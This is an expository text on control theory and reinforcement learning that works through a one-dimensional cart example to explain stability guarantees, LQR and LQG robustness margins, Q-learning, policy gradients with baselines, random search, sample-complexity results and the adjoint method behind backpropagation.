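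A controller must be able to respect the limits at later steps as well as now. Suppose a cart is 2 units from a wall and moving towards it at 3 units per step, and its brake can take 1 off the speed before each move. Even with full braking, the cart will move 2 units and then 1 before it stops, so it can't avoid hitting the wall. A planner with a horizon of one step would accept the first move, which ends exactly at the wall, and then have no acceptable plan at the next step.

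*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution in which each plan must end in a *terminal set*, a set of states where a simple controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For the cart, this could be standing still on the right side of the wall. If the controller has such a plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can reuse the rest of the old plan and add "stay still" at the end. This property is called recursive feasibility.

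The argument assumes that the cart goes where the model predicts. To allow for disturbances, engineers tighten the limits, for example by planning to stop short of the wall. If a large disturbance still leaves the system in a state from which no plan can meet the limits, a planner that enforces them strictly fails to produce a plan. Many designs therefore allow a violation ε but penalize it by λ₁ε + λ₂ε².

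The linear term can prevent small, avoidable violations that a quadratic penalty alone would allow. Suppose the ideal push would be 3, the limit is 2, and the cost of a push is (u − 3)². Let ε be the amount by which the push exceeds the limit. With a penalty of 10ε², the best push is 2.09, since squaring makes the penalty for a small violation tiny. With a penalty of 2ε, the best push is exactly 2. In convex problems, which include quadratic programs of this kind, a large enough linear penalty makes the controller break a limit only when it has no alternative. This works for a limit like a preferred temperature range, but not for a motor's maximum force, which the motor can't exceed.

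### A quantity that falls along every path

A controller should bring the system to its target and keep it there, and engineers want to prove this without simulating every possible path. A target is *stable* if a system that starts close enough stays close, and *asymptotically stable* if the system also converges to the target.

The standard tool for these proofs is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction behaves like this. If a system has such a function, its target is stable. If the function also keeps falling by an amount that depends on the distance from the target, the system converges.

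The optimal cost-to-go is such a function. The Bellman equation says that J*(x) equals the cost of the present step plus J*(x′), so

J*(x′) − J*(x) = −(x² + u²)

Vernade and colleagues point out that the function falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. For the cart, it falls from 25.9 to 3.8, then to 0.55 and 0.08. A designer who solves the Riccati equation therefore gets a proof of stability along with the policy.

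The proof doesn't require the policy to be optimal. The half-distance policy has its own cost-to-go, (5/3)x², which falls in the same way. The proof also works without a cost, because x² itself falls at every step for any k between 0 and 2. But there is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function for nonlinear systems. Vernade and colleagues count thousands of adaptive control papers over three decades that deal largely with constructing these functions.

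When future costs are discounted, the optimal policy can be unstable even if the model is perfect. For example, the system x′ = 2x + u is unstable without control. With the usual cost x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.3, its optimal policy is u = −0.92x, which multiplies x by 1.08 at each step. The error grows forever, but the total discounted cost stays finite because the discount shrinks later costs faster than they grow. A discount factor above one third would make the optimal policy for this system stable.

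### When the model is wrong

No model is exact. Suppose first that x′ = x + u is right except for bumps of at most size d. Since each step leaves only 38% of the existing error, the bumps add up to at most

d(1 + 0.382 + 0.382² + …) = 1.62d

in the long run, wherever the cart started. Schoellig and colleagues call this kind of property *input-to-state stability*. The effect of the starting point dies out, and the size of the disturbance limits what remains.

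A wrong coefficient is more dangerous. Suppose the designer assumes x′ = x + u, but the true cart follows x′ = x + bu because its motor is stronger or weaker than expected. The computed policy then gives

x′ = (1 − 0.618b)x

The cart comes to rest if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which means b must be between 0 and about 3.24.

| True b | Factor per step | Total cost from x = 4 | Lowest possible cost for that b |
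|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 81.7 | 17.6 |
| 3.3 | −1.04 | unlimited | 17.4 |

If the motor has half the expected strength, the policy is still nearly optimal. If the motor is three times as strong as expected, each push makes the cart overshoot to almost the same distance on the other side, and the cost is more than four times the minimum. If b is negative, as when the motor is wired backwards, every push increases the error.

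The policy tolerates a good deal of error. Linear-quadratic regulators in general are guaranteed some tolerance in continuous time, where the controller corrects itself at every instant. They keep the system stable if an actuator's strength is at least half its expected value, with no upper limit. This tolerance is called the *gain margin*. They also tolerate a phase lag of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle, which is called the *phase margin*.

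A system with one state variable shows where the half comes from. If x changes at the rate ax + u, with the usual cost, the optimal policy is u = −kx with k = a + √(a² + 1). The system is stable if k is greater than a. The optimal k is more than 2a, so half of it still keeps the system stable. A larger k only makes x return to zero faster.

The guarantee has practical value. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares a linear-quadratic design with another design for an aircraft that tends to rock from side to side. The two designs had equally large margins in the case tested, but only the linear-quadratic design's margins were guaranteed at every flight condition.

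The cart has a finite upper limit because it moves in discrete steps and can overshoot before the controller measures again. Some other discrete systems tolerate much smaller changes. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, give an example with two state variables and a penalty of σ on effort. If σ is small, raising the actuator's strength by a fraction 2√σ makes the system unstable. At σ = 0.0001, that is an increase of 2%. The range from 0 to 3.24 is therefore specific to the cart and should not be expected of discrete-time regulators in general.

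### Acting on an estimated state

So far the controller has measured the whole state, but often it can't. For example, a cart might have a noisy position sensor and no speed sensor. The classical solution is the *Kalman filter*, which combines the model's predictions with the measurements to estimate the state. The controller then applies the usual policy to the estimate. This combination, called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control, is optimal if the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and the model is right.

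Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, even though the regulators inside them do.

The proof is a single example in continuous time, with two state variables and one sensor. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by the strength that the filter assumes. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df)

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Here q is the price of errors in the state, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances. If both are 1, an actuator that is 6% too strong makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. By raising q and σ, one can make the tolerance as small as one likes.

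The filter also uses the model, so its predictions are wrong when the actuator is stronger than the model assumes. The controller then responds to the wrong estimate with another push of the wrong size. A high q makes the controller react strongly to the estimate, and a high σ makes the filter react strongly to each measurement, so errors continue around the feedback loop with little damping.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version. The optimal controller keeps the system stable only if the gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the assumed value. The plant in this example is unstable without control, but stable plants can also have similarly poor margins.

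The problem also occurs in practice, though these examples may seem contrived, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge of their own discrete version. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) describes it in an alignment system at the LIGO observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. The margins got worse as the design put more weight on the distance at which the detector could pick up merging neutron stars. The hand-tuned controller performed less well but met the stability requirements.

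Doyle showed that no single tolerance for model error holds for all systems, but individual LQG controllers can still be robust. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that a controller computed from a slightly wrong model stabilises the true system if the error is small enough. How small depends on the system, so a designer has to check the margins of each controller separately.

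If the margins are too small, the designer can give up some performance to widen them. One old method is to design the filter for more noise than there really is. Another is *H-infinity* control, which limits how much the system can amplify a disturbance in the worst case. The LIGO design adds a limit of this kind to the LQG problem. Lee and colleagues note that there are some systems no controller can make robust. The engineer may then have to move a sensor or change the machine.

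### Why stability usually comes first

According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement learning is almost synonymous with the search for optimal behaviour, while control engineers have historically treated optimality as secondary to stability. They say this is because reinforcement learning developed with simulators, where a program can fail millions of times with little harm, whereas control engineers design for physical plants, where a failure can wreck the equipment or hurt someone.

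The cart suggests another reason. The half-distance policy has a cost 3% higher than the optimal policy, while the cost of a policy that becomes unstable has no upper limit. The 3% figure also assumes that the model and the cost function are exactly right. An error in the model's value for the motor's strength can easily matter more, so it seems sensible to give up a few per cent for a larger stability margin.

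Stability alone is a low standard, however. The policy u = −0.001x also brings the cart to rest, but it takes about 693 steps to halve the distance. Engineers therefore still optimise, but tend to do so among designs with acceptable margins.

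## Learning a controller from reward alone

A learner that doesn't have the equation x′ = x + u can't calculate the best push in advance. It can still push the cart, see where the cart goes and receive a reward for the step. *Model-free* methods improve the policy from this experience without first fitting an equation to the cart's motion. Some learn the value of each action and choose the best one, while others adjust the policy directly by making high-scoring actions more likely.

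### Learning the value of each action

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, u) for every state and action. Each time the learner takes action u in state x, receives the reward r and arrives in x′, it changes one entry:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ r + γ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

The term in brackets is the new estimate minus the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the best value in the table for the next state. The step size α sets how much of the difference the learner corrects. The rule replaces the average over all possible transitions in the Bellman optimality equation with one observed transition.

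Suppose the cart can stand only at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a push either leaves it where it is or moves it a whole number of units towards 0. Because the learner is minimising costs, the update uses a minimum instead of a maximum. All entries start at zero, there is no discount, and α can be 1 because nothing is random. From 2, the learner pushes −1. The step costs 4 + 1 = 5 and the cart arrives at 1, where both entries are still zero, so Q(2, −1) becomes 5. This is too low because it leaves out the cost of getting from 1 to 0. Once the learner has tried both actions at 1 a few times, their entries settle at 2 for pushing −1 and 3 for doing nothing. The next time it pushes −1 from 2, the entry becomes 5 + 2 = 7, which is correct. Information about later costs spreads backwards through the table in this way, one transition at a time.

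The update uses the best next action even if the learner goes on to take a different one. The learner can therefore explore and still estimate the values of the best policy.

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, give Watkins's convergence condition. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, the estimates converge to the true values with probability one if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The step sizes for each entry must also shrink at a suitable pace:

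Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

An infinite sum of the step sizes α lets an estimate recover from any starting value, and a finite sum of their squares makes random errors average out. Setting α = 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both conditions.

The learner must keep trying everything. Sutton and colleagues call this requirement weak because any algorithm that could solve the problem would have to meet it. But it seems demanding on a grid with 10²⁴ points, and the theorem gives no limit on how many trials the learner needs.

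For large problems, a formula or a neural network has to replace the table. The learner can then treat r + γ max Q(x′, u′) as the target in a supervised example, but this target changes whenever the estimates do. In 1991 nobody knew whether the convergence guarantee would still hold, and in general it doesn't. Q-learning with a neural network combines approximate values, targets built from its own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating, and this combination can make the estimates grow without limit.

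Taking the maximum is also awkward when a push can be any real number, because the learner has to search for the best push at every step.

### Following the slope of a policy

Policy gradient methods don't need that maximum. They give the policy adjustable parameters θ and change θ in the direction that raises the expected return. For the cart, θ could be the k in u = −kx, with random noise added to the push. The *policy gradient theorem* shows that this direction can be found without a model, even though changing θ also changes which states the cart visits.

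Write τ for a complete run and R(τ) for its return. The probability of the run is

P(τ) = p(x₀) π(u₀ | x₀) p(x₁ | x₀, u₀) π(u₁ | x₁) p(x₂ | x₁, u₁) …

The expected return is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all runs, so its gradient is the sum of ∇P(τ)R(τ). Since ∇P = P ∇ln P, one can write this as an average over runs:

∇E[R] = E[ R(τ) ∇ln P(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the system's behaviour don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

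∇E[R] = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ln π(uₜ | xₜ) ]

An action can't affect the rewards that came before it, and on average these contribute nothing to its term. That leaves the rewards from step t onwards, whose average, given xₜ and uₜ, is the action value:

∇E[R] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q^π(xₜ, uₜ) ∇ln π(uₜ | xₜ) ]

The system's dynamics still determine which states and rewards occur, but the learner samples them by acting. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm runs the policy, uses the observed return in place of the action value Q^π to estimate the policy gradient, and takes a step along that estimate.

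Suppose a problem has one situation, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, and p₂ is a logistic function of θ. The gradient of expected reward with respect to θ is then p₁p₂(s₂ − s₁). Apart from the step size, this is also the average change in p₂ under the reward-inaction rule, so that learning automaton was already following a policy gradient on average.

#### Imitating one's own actions

A policy gradient step looks a lot like supervised learning. If a teacher had chosen the actions, the standard supervised method would make them more likely by taking steps along ∇ln π(u | x). A policy gradient learner takes the same steps towards its own actions, multiplied by their scores. For a policy that draws pushes from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to m is

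(u − m)/σ²

A positive weight moves the mean towards the push that the learner has just tried, and a negative weight moves it away.

If all the weights were equal, the learner would imitate itself and, on average, change nothing:

E[∇ln π(u | x)] = Σ π(u | x) ∇ln π(u | x) = ∇ Σ π(u | x) = ∇1 = 0

All the learning therefore comes from differences between scores. The same identity means that subtracting any *baseline* b(x) from the return doesn't change the average step, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action.

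### The price of a score

The baseline makes a large difference to the noise, as the cart shows. Let the cart stand at x = 1 and let the learner try pushes u = 0.1e, where e is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that optimal pushes follow. The learner then receives the total cost

C(u) = 1 + u² + 1.618(1 + u)² = 2.618 + 3.236u + 2.618u²

The slope at u = 0 is 3.24, so a push towards the target lowers the cost. The learner doesn't have this formula. Its estimate of the slope from a single trial is the cost times u/σ²:

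10e · C(0.1e) = 26.18e + 3.24e² + 0.26e³

The estimate is right on average, because e² averages 1 and the odd powers of e average zero. But its standard deviation is about 27, more than eight times the slope.

Nearly all of this noise comes from the first term, and so from the 2.618 in the cost. That constant is the same for every push, so it doesn't indicate which push is better. Because the cost is always positive, the estimate always has the same sign as e, so the learner moves away from whatever it has just tried, which is the wrong direction half the time.

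Subtracting a baseline of 2.618 removes the first term and reduces the standard deviation to about 4.7. The size of the estimate is still noisy, but its sign is now correct unless e is below −12, which almost never happens.

| Weight on each trial | Standard deviation of one estimate | Trials to find the slope to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 27.4 | 7,150 |
| Cost minus 2.618 | 4.7 | 210 |

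If a teacher told the learner that the correct push is −0.618, one lesson would be enough. A learner that receives only scores gets just a decent estimate of the slope at one point from 210 trials, and it needs a new estimate after each step. It also has to find the baseline, for instance by averaging earlier costs.

Without a baseline, smaller random pushes increase the standard deviation. It rises to about 262 with σ = 0.01, because the differences between pushes shrink while the constant doesn't. With σ = 1 it falls to 13, but the pushes then add an average of 2.6 to the cost of each trial, compared with 0.026 at σ = 0.1.

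Learning from scores can take fewer trials than this. A learner could try pushes of exactly 0.1 and −0.1 and divide the difference in cost by 0.2, which gives 3.236 with no error. This works because nothing in the example is random except the learner's own pushes. If each measured cost also contained noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same calculation would have an error of about 7, and the learner would again have to average hundreds of trials.

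The example also makes learning easier by including only one random push. In a long run, all the other random pushes affect the return too, which adds noise to the weight on each action.

### Adding a critic

*Actor-critic* methods reduce this noise with a learned value function. The policy is the actor, and the critic is an estimate v(x) of the policy's value function, with parameters w. After each step, the learner computes

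d = r + γv(x′) − v(x)

It then adjusts both parts, with step sizes α and β:

critic: w ← w + β d ∇v(x)

actor: θ ← θ + α d ∇ln π(u | x)

The critic moves its estimate for x towards the reward plus its estimate for the next state. For the actor, −v(x) acts as the baseline and γv(x′) replaces the rewards from the rest of the run. If v is exactly the policy's value function, the average of d after taking action u is Q^π(x, u) − V^π(x). This is the *advantage* of the action, or how much better it is than the policy's average. In the cart example, a critic could supply the term 1.618(1 + u)², and the learner would then need to observe only the cost of one step.

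Vernade and colleagues describe the scheme as approximate policy iteration. The critic evaluates the policy and the actor improves it, but neither step has to finish before the other proceeds.

A critic replaces some of the noise with bias. If it estimates the remaining cost as 0.5x² instead of 1.618x², the actor moves toward a push of −0.33 instead of −0.62, however many trials it averages. This error goes away only if the critic improves, which it must do while the policy it is evaluating keeps changing.

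In deep reinforcement learning, both parts are neural networks. The learner usually stores past transitions in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it, which makes better use of each transition. But the stored states don't occur in the proportions that the policy gradient theorem requires, and Vernade and colleagues note that algorithms typically ignore the mismatch. They also warn that the critic's update can diverge when the critic is a neural network. Some popular algorithms follow the critic's slope with respect to the action instead of weighting by scores. Soft actor-critic and other popular algorithms use practical remedies, such as training two critics to reduce overestimation and changing the targets slowly. None of these remedies is guaranteed to work, and the policy can be unstable or break limits while it is learning.

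### Random search over whole policies

Instead of adding noise to every action, a learner can add noise once to the policy's parameters and then complete a run without further noise. *Random search* picks a random direction z, runs the policy with parameters θ + νz and again with θ − νz, and uses the difference in total reward:

θ ← θ + α [ R(θ + νz) − R(θ − νz) ] z

It averages this step over several directions. Whatever the two runs have in common cancels, much as it does with a baseline.

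Random search is at least fifty years old, and in 2018 many researchers believed that it needed far more data than methods that explore through actions. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tested this belief on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to swim, hop, walk or run. Their policies multiplied the state by a matrix, without a neural network. They refined the basic search by dividing each step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescaling the state variables to similar ranges and, in some versions, ignoring the least promising directions.

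The comparison was based on the number of runs each method needed to reach a set reward. The methods included natural gradient, which corrects the policy gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, and TRPO, a popular method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

| Task | Random search (best version) | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
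| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

On the Humanoid task, random search found linear policies with average rewards above 11,500, the highest published at the time. On a machine with 48 processors, half of 100 training runs reached a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes. The fastest competing method took about 10 minutes on 1,440 processors.

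The comparison wasn't entirely even. Mania and colleagues took their competitors' figures from earlier papers. They also removed a bonus for not falling over from the training reward, because it led the search to policies that just stood still. The table averages three training runs per task, with settings tuned on those same runs. When they repeated the training with 100 new random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where the rate was only 20%. On Half-Cheetah, soft actor-critic reached a reward of about 11,500 after ten million time steps, against 5,024 for random search. So the experiment mainly exposed weaknesses in the benchmarks and in the habit of testing on a handful of runs, and didn't establish random search as the best method.

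*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) followed up with an explanation based on the number of dimensions searched. In its example, adding noise to the actions amounts to a random search in 6,000 dimensions, while adding noise to the parameters searches only 17. Six actions at each of 1,000 steps would account for the 6,000.

The number of parameters matters because a perturbation in a random direction measures the slope only in that direction. With D parameters and no other noise, estimating the gradient to within about 10% takes roughly 100(D + 1) random directions. That is 200 for one parameter and 7,300 for the 72 parameters of a linear policy with 12 state variables and 6 actions. By this estimate, parameter noise should lose its advantage when the policy is a large neural network and the runs are short.

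Deep reinforcement learning is still the usual choice for hard locomotion problems. Schoellig and colleagues credit its progress to good synthetic data and massively parallel computing, which make it practical to run the many trials it needs. Writing in 2026, they still call model-free methods "data hungry".

### What the theorems guarantee for the linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator lets researchers measure how far a learned policy is from the best possible one, because the Riccati equation gives the optimal controller exactly. Benchmarks without a known optimum don't allow this, so Mania and colleagues proposed the regulator as a test. Their random search found nearly optimal controllers for a difficult instance, but it needed more data than methods that learn a model.

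Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that policy gradient finds the optimal policy for this problem. This wasn't obvious, because the cost is not a convex function of the policy, so gradient methods could in principle get stuck. With three or more state variables, two policies can both stabilise the system even though their average does not.

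They can't get stuck here because the cost C(K) of the policy u = −Kx is *gradient dominated*. For some constant λ,

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ ‖∇C(K)‖²

where K* is optimal. If the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the only flat point is the optimum. On the cart, with x² averaging 1 at the start, the cost of the policy u = −kx is just the earlier formula for P. Between k = 0 and k = 2, its slope is zero only at the optimal k, 0.618.

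The remaining danger is instability. As k approaches 0 or 2, the cost rises to infinity and its slope becomes very steep. A gradient step with step size 0.1 improves k from 0.5 to 0.589. At k = 0.1, however, the slope is −49, so the same step size moves k to 5.03, where every push makes the error about four times as large. Fazel and colleagues therefore had to choose a step size small enough for the starting policy.

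With exact gradients, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable gap between the policy's cost and the optimum. Without a model, the learner estimates the gradient by perturbing K at random and observing the cost of each run, as in random search. The number and length of the runs needed are polynomial in 1/ε, the number of state variables n, and several properties of the system. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This bound is nearly 100% for n = 12 but only 63% for the cart, where n = 1.

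The theorem depends on some conditions:

- The dynamics are linear, and only the starting state is random.
- The starting states vary in every direction. A cart that always started at 0 would never incur a cost, so there would be nothing to learn from.
- The initial policy already stabilises the system.

The last condition, that the learner starts with a stabilising controller, is the most demanding. For the cart, doing nothing has infinite cost, so a learner that starts there has no slope to follow. Fazel and colleagues suspect that local search methods can't avoid this condition, but suggest that a finite horizon would remove the need for it. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) drops the condition.

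#### Fewer interactions

A polynomial amount of data can still be enormous, so later papers worked on lowering the exponent. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) reports that the data requirement fell from 1/ε⁴ in early work to 1/ε² and then 1/ε. Making the gap ε ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data at 1/ε⁴, but only ten times as much at 1/ε.

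*Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) reaches the 1/ε rate. Its proof counts only the runs that have not yet triggered a stopping rule. Their average gap after k updates is at most a small fraction of ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/k. The 2025 paper gets the same rate for natural gradient on systems with random disturbances by using one set of data for all updates instead of collecting new data for each.

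The newest result concerns the reliability of a learner that updates its policy after a roughly constant number of interactions (Li and Xie, 2026, *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*). Earlier guarantees for such frequent updates held only with a fixed probability, or on average under the assumption that every policy was stable during learning. That assumption leaves out the main difficulty, which is that one unlucky update can make the cost infinite and leave the learner with no usable gradient.

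Li and Xie prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the policy stays stable throughout and comes within ε of the optimum after a number of interactions of order

polylog(1/δ)/ε

Here "polylog" means a power of the logarithm. Reducing the chance of failure, δ, from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/δ), so the polylog term grows fairly slowly as the required certainty rises. The learner still needs a stabilising policy to start from.

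### Learning the model first

A learner without a model could also use its experience to build one. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) analyses this approach. The learner runs N separate experiments with random pushes, each starting from zero, and estimates A and B by least squares. It then bounds the error in these estimates and designs a controller that stabilises every system within the bounds.

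Suppose there are n state variables and d actions, and the disturbances follow a bell curve. If N is large enough, the extra cost relative to the optimum is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√( (n + d) log(1/δ) / N )

The constant depends on the system and is smaller if the pushes and disturbances move every part of the state strongly, since the learner can't estimate the behaviour of a part that hardly moves. The method doesn't need a stabilising policy to start with. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, controllers computed from the estimated model alone often failed to stabilise the true system, even with plenty of data, while the cautious design succeeded with few observations.

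The square-root bound is loose for small errors because the cost is flat near its minimum. On the cart, an error of 0.1 in k adds 1.8% to the cost, and an error of 0.05 adds only 0.45%. The error in a good estimate shrinks like 1/√N, so the extra cost of a controller computed from it shrinks like 1/N. A gap ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as much data, as with the 1/ε rate for policy gradient, whereas the bound implies 100 times as much.

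A fair comparison needs both methods on the same problem. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, provide one. They chose systems in which effort is free and the best action cancels the predictable part of the next state. The learner gets N runs of T steps each. Here is how the extra cost depends on the size of the problem when N is large, with an example for 12 state variables, 6 actions and 100 steps:

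| Method | Extra cost, up to a constant | Relative to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, in effect no baseline | T²dn³/N | 1,440,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function as baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,200 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage as weight | d²n/N | 6 |

The last column assumes equal constants, so only its rough pattern matters. The first row is an upper bound and the others are lower bounds, which means policy gradient could do even worse. Tu and Recht also prove that no method using linear feedback with random noise can improve on nd/N across this family of systems.

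All four methods depend on N in the same way, so the gap comes from the factors of n, d and T. Each transition gives the model learner n numbers about how the system moves, while a score is only one number. Better baselines remove much of the gap, but Tu and Recht supply exact baselines, which a real learner would have to estimate from the same runs. Tu and Recht find a similar gap when evaluating a fixed policy, where the error grows like n² with a learned model and n³ with a standard model-free method.

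These results cover one convenient family of systems, one policy gradient algorithm with a particular schedule of step sizes, and very large N, so they don't rule out a better model-free method. The model learner also has an advantage because it is given the cost function to plan with. A learner that received only scores would have to fit this function too. With 12 state variables and 6 actions, a quadratic cost has up to 171 coefficients, so this would take more data, but far less than a million times more.

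The contrast is sharpest in a system without noise. Li and Xie point out that a constant number of interactions can then identify the system exactly, as long as the states and actions are varied enough. For 12 state variables and 6 actions, 18 suitable transitions determine A and B. In the same setting, the number of interactions the policy gradient learner needs grows like 1/ε.

The usual reason to do without a model is to save computation. Li and Xie argue that a model-based learner has to collect a fair amount of data before its first improvement and then do substantial calculations for each later one, while a model-free learner that needs little computation can improve steadily from the start. Sutton and colleagues made a similar case in 1991 for nonlinear optimal control, where deriving a policy from a model takes a great deal of computation. They conceded that the choice matters little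 for linear regulation, where the computation is simple.

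## How a model turns a score into a direction for change

With the cart at x = 1, a learner that had only its scores needed about 210 trials to find the slope of the cost to within 10%. A designer who knows that x′ = x + u can calculate that slope, and then the best push, without moving the cart. Although optimal control ends with a correct action for every state, it starts from evaluation rather than instruction. The designer has a cost function, which only evaluates actions, and must calculate which ones are correct.

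At x = 1 the cost of a step is 1 + u², which is lowest with no push (u = 0). The correct push is −0.618, which the designer can find only by using the model to work out how each push changes later costs. The designer chooses the weights on errors and effort, as Vernade and colleagues note, but can do so without knowing which controller will result.

A cost formula can score any action, not only the one taken, but x² + u² alone gives the cost of a different push for only one step. The model predicts where that push would have led, so the designer can compare actions without taking them.

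### Three signals about one push

Suppose the cart is at 1, the controller doesn't push, and optimal pushes follow. As before, a first push of u would give a total cost of 2.618 + 3.236u + 2.618u². Here is what three kinds of signal would contain:

| Signal | Value at x = 1, u = 0 | What a learner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.618 | Compare it with the score of another push |
| Direction (the slope) | 3.236 | Change the push in the negative direction |
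| Correct action | −0.618 | Make that push next time |

The slope alone doesn't determine how far to change the push. A learner that subtracts 0.1 times the slope from its push moves it to −0.32 and lowers the cost to 1.85, close to the minimum of 1.618. If it subtracts the whole slope, it moves the push to −3.24 and raises the cost to 19.6. To calculate the right distance, the learner also needs the curvature, which is 5.236 here. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives 0.618, the distance to the best push.

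The slope's advantage over the score grows with the number of actions. A run with six actions at each of 1,000 steps produces one total score but has 6,000 slopes, one for each action.

### Signals and models in one table

The next table sorts some methods by the signal they start from and by what they use about the dynamics.

| Signal | No model | Learned model | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Q-learning, REINFORCE, random search | A regulator computed from estimated dynamics; pole balancing with a forward model | Dynamic programming, the linear-quadratic regulator, model predictive control |
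| Direction | Obeying a coach who calls "push harder" | Correcting a reach that ended "too far left", with a learned model of the arm | The same correction, with the arm's known geometry |
| Correct action | Widrow and Smith's pole-balancer | Copying a teacher and testing the copy in a learned model | Copying a teacher and testing the copy in an exact simulator |

Q-learning and classical optimal control are in the same row, but they differ in what knowledge of the dynamics they use. Optimal control uses a model to get from a score to a direction for change, or even to the correct action. A method can also ignore a model it has. Much of robot learning, for example, takes place in simulators, which are models, but uses only the scores they produce.

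"Too far left" gives a direction for the hand, but the learner has to change the joints. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, showed that a learned model can turn an error in the outcome into a correction to the actions, so supervised learning works even when an unknown system lies between the actions and the desired outcome.

### Passing costs backwards through a model

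Control engineers have had an efficient way to calculate slopes since the early 1960s. In *Mates of Costate*, Recht (2016) repeats an attribution of the method to a 1961 paper by Bryson. The method runs the model x′ = f(x, u) forwards with some sequence of actions, stores the states, and then works backwards from the last step.

Let pₜ be the change in the total cost from step t onwards per unit of change in xₜ, with all actions held fixed. Changing xₜ affects the cost of step t and also shifts the next state, so

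pₜ = ∂c/∂xₜ + (∂f/∂xₜ)ᵀ pₜ₊₁

Engineers call pₜ the *costate* or *adjoint variable*. A change in the action affects the cost in the same two ways:

slope for uₜ = ∂c/∂uₜ + (∂f/∂uₜ)ᵀ pₜ₊₁

For the cart, these become pₜ = 2xₜ + pₜ₊₁ and 2uₜ + pₜ₊₁. If the cart starts at 1 and the first push is 0, it is still at 1 at step 1. Optimal pushes then take it to 0.382, 0.146 and so on. Starting the backward pass at step 5 gives

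| Step t | Position xₜ | 2xₜ | Costate pₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.21 |

Including all the later steps gives p₁ = 2(1 + 0.382 + 0.146 + …) = 3.236. Since the first push is 0, p₁ is also the slope for that push.

The recursion holds the later pushes fixed, whereas a real controller would respond to the changed position. Both cases give the same slope here only because the later pushes are optimal, so a tiny change in them has almost no effect on the cost. If half-distance pushes followed instead, the slope would be 4 with those pushes held fixed and 3.33 with the controller responding. Computing the slope for a policy requires including the policy's response in ∂c/∂x and ∂f/∂x.

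Recht derives the recursion with Lagrange multipliers. Each step of the model becomes a constraint, and p is the price of violating it:

L = Σ c(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ pₜ₊₁ᵀ ( f(xₜ, uₜ) − xₜ₊₁ )

Setting the derivative with respect to each p to zero gives the forward run, and doing the same for each state gives the backward recursion. The derivative with respect to each action is then the slope for that action.

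#### The same calculation in a neural network

*Backpropagation*, the standard way to train neural networks, is the same procedure. The layers are the time steps, the activations are the states, and the weights are the actions. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so the procedure adds up their slopes over the steps, which gives *backpropagation through time*. *KPFlow* (2025) describes this as the adjoint method applied to the network's unfolded dynamics.

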